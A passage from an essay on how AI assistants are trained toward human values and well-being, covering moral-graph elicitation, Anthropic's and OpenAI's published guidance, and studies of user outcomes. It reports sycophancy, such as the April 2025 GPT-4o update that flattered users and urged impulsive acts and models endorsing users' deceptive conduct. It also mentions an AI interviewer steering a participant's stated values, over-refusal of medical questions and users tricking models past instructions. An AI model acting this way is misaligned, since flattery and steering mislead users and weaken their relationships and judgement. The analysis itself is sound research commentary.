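The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he won't do his homework. The third is a question about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

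Afterwards, 89.1 per cent said they felt well represented. The paper's abstract also reports that 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, but each participant was asked about only a tiny part of it. Participants saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their card had ended up in a fair position. The result is still impressive, since people don't usually enjoy hearing that somebody else's values are wiser than theirs.

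For comparison, the researchers ran two online deliberations of 300 people each, in which participants voted on one another's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation got better ratings on every relevant question. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Moral Graph participants had just spent several minutes with an attentive interviewer who put their thoughts into words, and they might have felt well represented whatever happened to their cards later.

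There are some signs that the graph can pick out expertise. Women who had considered having an abortion most often produced a card called "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers included more people's judgements, this card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. But this is one card, from about a fifth of 60 conversations. Participants were also just as likely to endorse cards written for a different prompt as cards written for their own, at about 38 per cent each. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards carry over to new situations, but it could equally mean that many are vague enough to suit almost anything.

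The 2024 paper left training a model on the graph to future work but sketched two methods. Annotators could rate a model's answers by how well they follow the top card for the situation, or developers could train a reward model, which scores answers, to prefer those that follow wiser cards. Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, described fine-tuning an open model on synthetic data as the next step and raised $5,550. The Meaning Alignment Institute also listed a large "synthetic moral graph" among its funded projects, to serve as a basis for this training.

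The result seems to be the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 that the institute trained on synthetic conversations about values. It shows that developers can fine-tune a model on an explicit representation of values. It is much weaker evidence about whether the values of 500 real people can steer a model. The appeal of the original graph was that people had put their own values into it and checked where they ended up, which gave them a reason to accept it that a synthetic graph doesn't provide.

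### A values card for Mara

An interview with Mara might produce a card like this one:

*Being someone he can lean on*: help people stay close to a parent who needs them.

- MOMENTS when he wants to manage his own buttons and I can wait
- SIGNS that he is frightened or ashamed when he only seems difficult
- STORIES of his that nobody else would know to ask about
- CHANCES to be as patient with him as he once was with me

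Suppose Mara asks whether to hire a caregiver and go back to work, and a model drafts three answers. The first is that she should take the job because she and her father will get used to it. The second is that she should stay with him because she would regret leaving. The third is that she could hire someone for the nights and the heavy lifting, and be with him herself during the hours when he most likes company. An annotator following the card would probably rank the third answer first and the advice to take the job last. The machine that added up pleasant hours would have recommended the job as long as her father liked the caregiver.

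The card doesn't mention Mara's broken nights, so an answer that ruined her sleep could still score well. A card from a man who wore himself out looking after his wife might correct this. It might be called *Care that can last* and list signs that tiredness is making him short-tempered, along with people who would help if he asked. If most participants thought it wiser to move from Mara's card to his, the model would use his card to answer her, and might ask whether she has brothers who could help.

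Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a model can then offer people a deeper value that they would recognise as their own. They often would, but the advice Mara receives depends on the meanings that other participants rate most highly, which may not be the meanings by which she understands her life. On Korsgaard's view, Mara's reasons come from identities she herself endorses, so it matters whether she accepts the change. The trial gives some reason to hope that people in her position would usually accept it.

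### Why a ranking or a written rule may not be enough

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for a family of methods like this, which they call "thick models of value". The "stack" runs from individual users, through AI systems and the companies that deploy them, to markets and governments. Information about what people value gets lost on the way up. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement, then a count of daily active users, then quarterly revenue.

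They blame this partly on the habit of representing values as preferences. A preference ordering can record that Mara ranks looking after her father above her job, but not why. The ranking would be the same if she loved him, if she had made a promise or if her relatives had pressed her into it. Her reason matters once circumstances change. Suppose her father moves in with her brother. She may want help arranging visits if she was acting out of love, or be glad to have her old life back if she was giving in to pressure.

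Economists have tried to filter out flawed preferences by ignoring choices people make when addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences alone can't settle what counts as addiction or as enough information, and that deciding this requires a view about what is good for people.

Written principles have a different weakness, which is that they can be too vague to determine what a model should do. A student might ask a chatbot instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers, and all three could be called helpful. If developers add "be safe" after something goes wrong, the model may start refusing every medical question. When people write in free text, they may also use slogans. Someone who writes "family values" may be expressing a considered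 view about raising children or just showing which side she is on.

Thick models restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values are right, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. A designer might accept only criteria that people treat as part of living well, or only norms that a real community follows. A designer might also test whether a norm helps people cooperate, or whether a new value improves on the one it replaces. With such a model, an assistant whose user wants "healthy living" might learn that she cares about vitality and joy in movement, instead of trying to optimise her blood test results. Edelman and colleagues also imagine AI agents that bargain on behalf of thousands of customers at once and pay a fitness company according to how well its members are doing.

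They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They list as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent as users would want.

The contrast with written principles is also less sharp than Edelman and colleagues suggest. A values card is a piece of text that usefully narrows the range of interpretations, but a model still has to work out what counts as a sign that an old man is ashamed. Training can also lose the reasons for preferring one answer to another. WiseLLama's developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and Edelman and colleagues count this among the preference-based techniques they criticise. The cards can influence which answer is marked as better, and anyone can look them up afterwards, but the training signal is only a ranking.

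### The standards of a good assistant

A machine can also have a role of its own. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that we should train an AI system to meet the standards of its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than to satisfy its user's preferences.

Part of their case concerns how machines usually represent preferences, as a total of rewards collected moment by moment. The hedonist's target, a sum of valence, has the same form. Suppose Mara once promised her father never to leave him with a stranger, then does so to spend an afternoon at work. Minute by minute, that afternoon could look exactly the same if she had never made the promise. A machine that adds up rewards for each minute will leave out the broken promise unless its designers include a record of it in the description of every minute.

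Preferences also change, and not always because people have learned something. Mara wanted different things before her father fell ill, and may want something else in five years. If hardship or pressure changes what she wants, it isn't clear whether the machine should serve her old preferences or her new ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we can't answer that without some standard beyond the preferences themselves.

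They point out that much existing training already relies on such standards. Developers who pay people to compare a model's answers usually ask them which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would enjoy more. These people are judging how good each one is *as an answer*, much as people judge a good party or a good father in Raz's examples.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them. When her options are too different to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. With Mara, it might find out what care would cost, ask what her father wants and describe how other carers have managed, but leave the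 decision to her.

An assistant that leaves the decision to Mara still has to choose what to tell her first, so its designer can't entirely avoid the dispute between the two views. Staying neutral is also justified only if the options are hard to compare. If hiring a caregiver would clearly make Mara's life more pleasant without making her father miserable, a hedonist would say that a neutral assistant is withholding good advice from her.

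### Duties that depend on the relationship

What an AI owes someone can depend on its role, and being an assistant is only one such role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine someone telling a chatbot that he is lonely, depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot says it can't discuss his personal life and suggests he seek support elsewhere. This might be a sensible boundary for a mathematics tutor, but it would be a serious failure for an app that screens people for mental health problems.

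Their model sorts the duties in a relationship by four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without keeping track of what they owe. Transaction means giving while expecting something comparable in return. The other two are hierarchy, where one person has authority over another, and mating. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others. A parent who doesn't feed a hungry child has done something terrible, whereas a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay may have done nothing unusual. Earlier work on the model measured these expectations in an American sample and found that they predicted people's moral judgements better than the two people's kinship or social closeness did.

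A machine can't simply copy the human pattern. It never gets tired, so a companion for Mara's father could listen to the same story forty times with the same apparent interest. Earp and colleagues assume that today's systems feel nothing, and think people may have needs that only other people can meet. One such need may be for love, which on some views is valuable partly because a person has limited attention to give. If so, part of what Mara gives her father by sitting with him is an afternoon she could have spent on something else.

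A relationship with an AI companion also usually involves a third party, the company that provides it. A nanny looks after a child under a contract with the parents, who care about the child for her own sake and would try to prepare her if the nanny had to leave. The company is in a position like the parents', but it has no built-in concern for the user. It can change the companion's behaviour overnight, as happened when an update stopped the app Replika from returning users' sexual advances. A target based on the role of friend therefore needs to cover the company's conduct as well as the machine's.

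Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, go further and doubt that alignment is a useful way to think about governing AI. They think it encourages people to picture society as a group with a shared goal that its members haven't yet worked out. In their view, people will never share all their goals, and societies function because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which varies with context and role and is often arbitrary. Among strangers it depends on norms, which they define as behaviour encouraged by a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. Among friends and family it depends more on their shared history, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner.

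They also think language models make the task easier than researchers once feared. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. A language model can already infer that somebody probably wants the phone back, and an operator can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. It may still stop following that role, as happens when users trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

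### Whose values the interviewer records

A method that uses a language model to draw out people's values may record the model's own suggestions. Klingefjord and colleagues publish one complete interview from the trial. The participant began by calling abortion murder. When the interviewer asked about her own experience, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The interviewer then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

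She objected that she couldn't support this for Muslims or Buddhists, because she thinks their religions are false. The interviewer answered that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She eventually accepted it, but "only with fellow Christians". The card in the paper has no such restriction, and the trial was meant to build a target for everybody. In this case, the interviewer got her to accept the card despite an objection that mattered to her.

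The researchers can reply that participants were able to edit their cards, and that people who started with ideological statements felt as well represented as anyone else. They also admit that the stories GPT-4 writes may sway people's judgements of wisdom, and suggest using real stories from participants' conversations instead. These replies help, but people might be just as satisfied with a card the interviewer had talked them into. Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about free-text methods, where it becomes hard to distinguish what users want from what they accepted because a model suggested it. Researchers could test for this by having different models interview the same people and comparing the cards. They could also tell each story in both directions, to see whether a good enough story makes people call any change wiser.

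Klingefjord and colleagues think that many conflicts disappear once people look behind their slogans to what they attend to. But this participant may have meant "abortion is murder" literally, believing that an unborn child has the same right to live as anyone else. That is a claim about what is true, and a card that describes what people attend to can't easily express it. Some of the agreement in the graph may therefore come from leaving out what people disagreed about.

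### Unjust roles

A machine can learn the roles people have without learning the roles they ought to have. Suppose that in Mara's town, people criticise a daughter who puts her father in someone else's care but say nothing to her brothers. By Leibo and colleagues' definition, the town has a norm that daughters should stay at home, and a machine that learned what is appropriate there would learn that norm too. The same problem arises with Hill's deferential wife. An interviewer might write her a sincere and detailed card about noticing what her husband needs.

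None of these researchers thinks that existing norms are right just because they exist. Leibo and colleagues say that a shared sense of appropriateness can also stabilise bad behaviour, and that people can change it by acting together. Earp and colleagues describe their model as an account of what people expect of each other and make their ethical recommendations separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target partly because oppressive norms may have shaped them.

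Moral Graph Elicitation can correct an unjust role, because participants might judge that the wife would be wiser if she chose by a card that left room for her own wishes. This is an advantage over recording her preferences, but it works only if most participants see the problem. Where nearly everyone admires a deferential wife, the arrow could point toward the card that favors deference. Wolf and Raz would say that the majority was mistaken, but the graph has no standard beyond the participants' judgments for correcting the mistake.

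### Communities that disagree

*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the project, states the goal of producing one model that Republicans, Democrats and people all over the world could consider wise. The trial covered only Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not yet know how the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. About 4 per cent of the time, they found no value that could settle a conflict, and the graph makes no recommendation in those cases. They expect some questions to be about who wins and who loses, and for those they suggest separate models for different people, or a vote.

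Another option is to add up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences fit a utility function, the machine's do too, and the machine always prefers what everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject these assumptions, arguing that people often have no settled preference between very different goods, and that comparing one person's gain with another's requires a further moral judgement.

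They propose that the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate its standards. If real negotiations fail, developers could use the standards that people would agree to under fair conditions. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could run its own system. They also expect people to agree on rules for a particular system more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. This is persuasive, since people who disagree about nearly everything still share traffic laws. Separate systems are less attractive in Mara's case, because her difficulty may be with her town, and a system that followed only the town's standards would give her the town's answer.

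### Those who can't be interviewed

Babies and hens can't describe what they attend to when choosing. If Mara's father developed severe dementia, he would no longer be able to take part in the interviews, just when other people's decisions affected him most. Negotiated standards similarly leave out the claims of those who can't bargain and have no one to bargain for them.

Others can partly speak for them. Mara's card already has a model look for signs that her father is frightened, and a farmer could produce one about noticing an animal's distress. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to people whom a system could harm most, and their idea of hypothetical agreement could extend to those who can't take part. But to work out what a hen would agree to, we would probably have to ask how its life feels to it. Such cases are much easier for the experience view, which counts any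 being that can feel, whatever its role. A target based on roles and meanings alone would need to take some account of experience to cover them.

### Whether the methods assume the meaning view

Klingefjord and colleagues call a criterion on a card "constitutive" if the person who attends to it *considers* this part of living well. A hedonist can agree that people think so, so the word doesn't commit the paper to the meaning view, though it may seem to. Their definition of wisdom also avoids relying on any ultimate principle, such as maximising pleasure. Edelman and colleagues come closer to the meaning view when they discuss criteria that are integral to flourishing, but they offer this as one of several ways to restrict what counts as a value. The accounts of relational norms and appropriateness concern how people should treat each other, and someone could accept them along with any theory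 of what makes a life good.

A hedonist could treat the cards as evidence, reading them as people's best guesses about where good experiences come from. Many of the cards list feelings, such as a sense of achievement or feelings of loyalty.

The two readings would lead to different designs if evidence about feelings conflicted with the cards. Suppose reliable measurements showed that people who chose by Mara's card felt worse for years than similar people who didn't, and that the people they cared for felt no better. Someone who regards the cards as evidence about feelings should then remove hers from the graph as a bad forecast. Someone who holds the meaning view could keep it and add a warning that people who follow it may feel worse. Moral Graph Elicitation doesn't measure how people's lives feel, so Mara's card would stay unless other participants preferred a different one. A machine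 trained on the graph would therefore often behave as if the meaning view were true, even if its designers had never taken a side.

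## What assistants in use are trained towards, and how their users fare

More than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, according to a figure that Laukkonen and colleagues cite. Presumably few of them use an assistant trained on a moral graph or on simulated emotion scores. The big companies train their assistants largely on ratings of answers and on written guidance about how to behave. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their guidance, so we can see what it implies about Mara's question. Researchers have also begun to study people who take the assistants' advice.

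### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. When Claude helps someone, it should consider what they want right now, the goal behind their request, the standards they take for granted, their right to make their own decisions, and their well-being. For well-being, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

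Hedonists can accept that wording, because they care about how a person feels over the long run as well as in the next hour. It rules out cheering Mara up tonight in a way that makes her miserable for a year, but it doesn't determine whether her flourishing consists in how the year feels.

Other passages lean slightly one way or the other. Anthropic wants people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", which is a test of experience. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we go back to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking would support that. But Anthropic also says that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is closer to Tiberius's theory. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can also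 give emotional support to someone who turns to it, but should show that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to impose its own idea of what is good for people, so it asks Claude to draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally regard flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care. These standards resemble those of a good friend, as in Raz's account of friendship, though a hedonist could defend each as a reliable way to make people happier.

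The neutrality is deliberate. Joe Carlsmith, who criticised the hedonists' argument from introspection, wrote significant parts of the document. Anthropic uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics turns out to give them.

Suppose Mara asks Claude only to polish her letter of resignation. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user mentions that his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code, and Claude might notice his stress and consider whether to bring it up. If Mara's flourishing depends on how she feels, Claude has a reason to ask how she will cope with years of broken nights. If it depends on living up to an identity she endorses, a more useful question would be whether the decision is really hers or her relatives'. Claude could ask both questions or only edit the letter, and the constitution leaves that choice to Claude's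 judgement.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI reorganised its guidance, the Model Spec, around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI explains it as helping people pursue "what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

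That is an instruction about whom to serve, not a desire theory of well-being, although it sounds like one. A hedonist could endorse it on the grounds that people usually know better than a chatbot what will make them happy. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the reorganisation, argues against going further because OpenAI would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society.

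OpenAI's Model Spec addresses conflicts between what a person wants now and in the longer run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. GPT can point out that a person may regret an angry email, or that a harder choice may better serve her "deeper commitments". But it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

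日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news site's comparison of the new Model Spec with the August version, describes a user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse and now asks for a chocolate lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore his earlier request, and flatly refusing would take that request too far, so GPT should ask whether he means to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more tightly, so that overriding an earlier rule takes real effort.

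The man has both wishes, and the Spec settles only how he should choose between them, not whether he is better off with the cake. On the experience view, that depends on how much he enjoys it and how he feels afterwards. On some meaning views, it could also matter whether he cares about being someone who keeps his resolutions.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ slightly on how their models should treat users' relationships. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and shouldn't become a substitute for them. Anthropic lists encouraging genuine connection among the things people generally recognise as care, but doesn't tie it to the user's goals in the same way. If both models behave as their makers intend, Claude might therefore do more than GPT to encourage contact with others when a man says he wants no company.

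Models don't always follow their developers' published guidance. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) tested sixteen models against their developers' guidance, using each company's own models as judges. It gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 84 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average of 79 per cent. Both models and both sets of guidance are now out of date, and a judge from the same company might share the tested model's blind spots.

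### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For the update discussed in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

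We can see how this might happen with some invented numbers. Suppose Mara describes a quarrel with her brother. A frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a tenth of the reward, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 7.7 to 6.3. If approval makes up four tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval makes up more than a third of the reward, even if nobody intended that result.

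The tests OpenAI ran before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This episode is only weak evidence against hedonism. A thumbs-up records a user's approval of one answer, probably within seconds of reading it. It doesn't measure how pleasant the answer was, let alone how the user felt the following week. The episode does count against training assistants on momentary approval, but both sides already had reasons to reject that.

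### Flattery and quarrels

Researchers have studied how people treat one another after using agreeable models, to find out whether the models do harm beyond giving worse advice. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first compared eleven models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

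The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a more critical reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to flatter them or not to. In both, people who received flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

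Cheng and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' replies. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. They present this result as exploratory, but it fits the idea that a good friend, hearing you complain about your sister, would bring up her side too.

The experiments compared flattering models with less flattering ones, so we can't tell how much flattery reduced people's willingness to repair a relationship compared with talking to nobody. They also measured intentions straight after one conversation. Repairing a relationship isn't always good for the person who does it. If Hill's deferential wife complained that her husband had bought a house without asking her, a model that took her side might do her more good than one that asked her to consider his feelings.

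A defender of the meaning view will say that people in these experiments preferred an adviser that was bad for their friendships. If being a good friend or sister is part of what makes a life good, a satisfied user can be worse off in a way that her rating doesn't show. A hedonist can reply that nobody measured how these people felt later. Most of us get a great deal of pleasure from our friends, so someone who lets a friendship lapse because a chatbot told her she was right may be lonelier later, which would make the flattery bad for her on the hedonist's view too.

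Neither side can cite the result against the other. A study that followed people for a year might help if some of them lost friends without feeling worse. The experience view would imply that these people were no worse off themselves, which many people would find hard to accept.

### Loneliness over four weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial that measured users' feelings, though only over a few weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. Participants used ChatGPT daily, either by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

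By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. Participants who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less, but they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. Comparisons between the assigned groups are more reliable because participants didn't choose their group. Those assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

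The averages are a problem for anyone who treats loneliness as a measure of social life as a whole, because loneliness is a feeling and time with friends is an activity. If a chatbot did reduce both, a hedonist could welcome the change, provided that people enjoyed their days as much as before. A defender of the meaning view would ask what had happened to people's friendships. This is the disagreement about the experience machine on a much smaller scale, except that people can stop using the chatbot.

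OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces benchmarks for emotional reliance and reports that the company, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. A related post described the worrying kind of reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. Because this description lists relationships separately from well-being, a tester can count a neglected friendship as a bad sign even if the user is content. But the figures measure the model's responses, and users could go on seeing less of their friends even if those responses were faultless.

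### Handing over one's own judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looks for subtler harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers used a model to flag conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and a severe risk of distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and personal life.

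In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may be the cause, but also that people may want to defer to someone else.

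The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. Users who seemed to have acted on judgements that weren't their own gave below-average ratings. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and later told Claude that they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it still rated the conversation highly.

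On Korsgaard's version of the meaning view, someone who lets Claude decide what a good daughter would do may have lost something even if she never regrets it. A hedonist can count regret as bad because it is unpleasant, but has no objection if she feels none and nothing worse follows. The two views therefore disagree more sharply about the contented users with false beliefs than about the other users. These users resemble people in Nozick's machine, except that they live among other people and may still discover that their beliefs are false. A thumbs-up is too crude a measure of how they feel, and a model reading a transcript may be wrong about what they believe.

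Not all deference is bad for people, either. Mara would be sensible to accept a model's advice on how to lift her father safely. That would fit the advice of Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin. In CNA Lifestyle's *3 ways to keep your relationship with AI in check*, he recommends using models to gather information about decisions such as whether to quit a job, but leaving the decision to the person herself or people who care about her.

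### Aiming at flourishing without defining it

If approval is a bad target and no theory of well-being is widely accepted, a developer might aim at several goods at once. Laukkonen and colleagues call their version of this "positive alignment". They compare most safety research to the psychology of fifty years ago, which studied illness far more than living well. A model can avoid every listed harm and still be useless, and they hope that a model trained towards something good would also flatter users less.

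Laukkonen and colleagues take their list of goods from research on flourishing, such as VanderWeele's. They expect the mixture to vary with culture and circumstances, and think users and communities should decide for themselves which mixture is best. A person could authorise a system to hold her to her longer-term goals, which they distinguish from a company setting those goals for her. She could also choose a system that just follows instructions.

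*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which turns a similar list into a test. Its 1,229 questions cover seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning, health, finances, and faith. Other language models judge many of the answers. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100, below the 90 that the researchers had set as a mark of good performance. Models did worst on faith, character and meaning.

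The benchmark combines the scores with a geometric mean so that a model can't make up for poor answers about meaning with excellent ones about money. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a low score on one dimension lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. We can apply the same rule to advice for Mara, using invented scores for how well each option serves her.

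| Advice | Happiness | Meaning | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Stay with her father | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 61.2 |

With an ordinary average and equal weights, the options tie. The machine recommends that Mara take the job if happiness gets more than half the weight, and that she stay if it gets less. The geometric mean breaks the tie in favour of staying, because that life's two scores are closer together. Using it also assumes that a life scoring zero for either happiness or meaning has no value, however high the other score. No hedonist would accept this about a happy life without meaning, and it contradicts *Meaning suffices* in the case of a meaningful life without happiness.

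A hedonist would give meaning weight only as a predictor of happiness. A defender of *Meaning adds* would give it some weight of its own, but the theory doesn't specify how much. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the designers divided the list. The benchmark combines happiness and life satisfaction in one of its seven dimensions, although the two diverged among the unemployed people whom Knabe and colleagues interviewed. If the designers had split that dimension, happiness and life satisfaction would each have had an eighth of the weight, and meaning's share would have fallen from a seventh to an eighth.

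Laukkonen and colleagues would probably let Mara set the weights. That respects her more than a formula chosen by a company, and it may be the best anyone can do for a decision about her own life. But she may set them differently when rested than at three in the morning, and the system would then need a rule for which setting counts. Hill's deferential wife would set hers to favour her husband. Many people would never change the defaults, so the company would still have to choose how much weight to give an hour of happiness.
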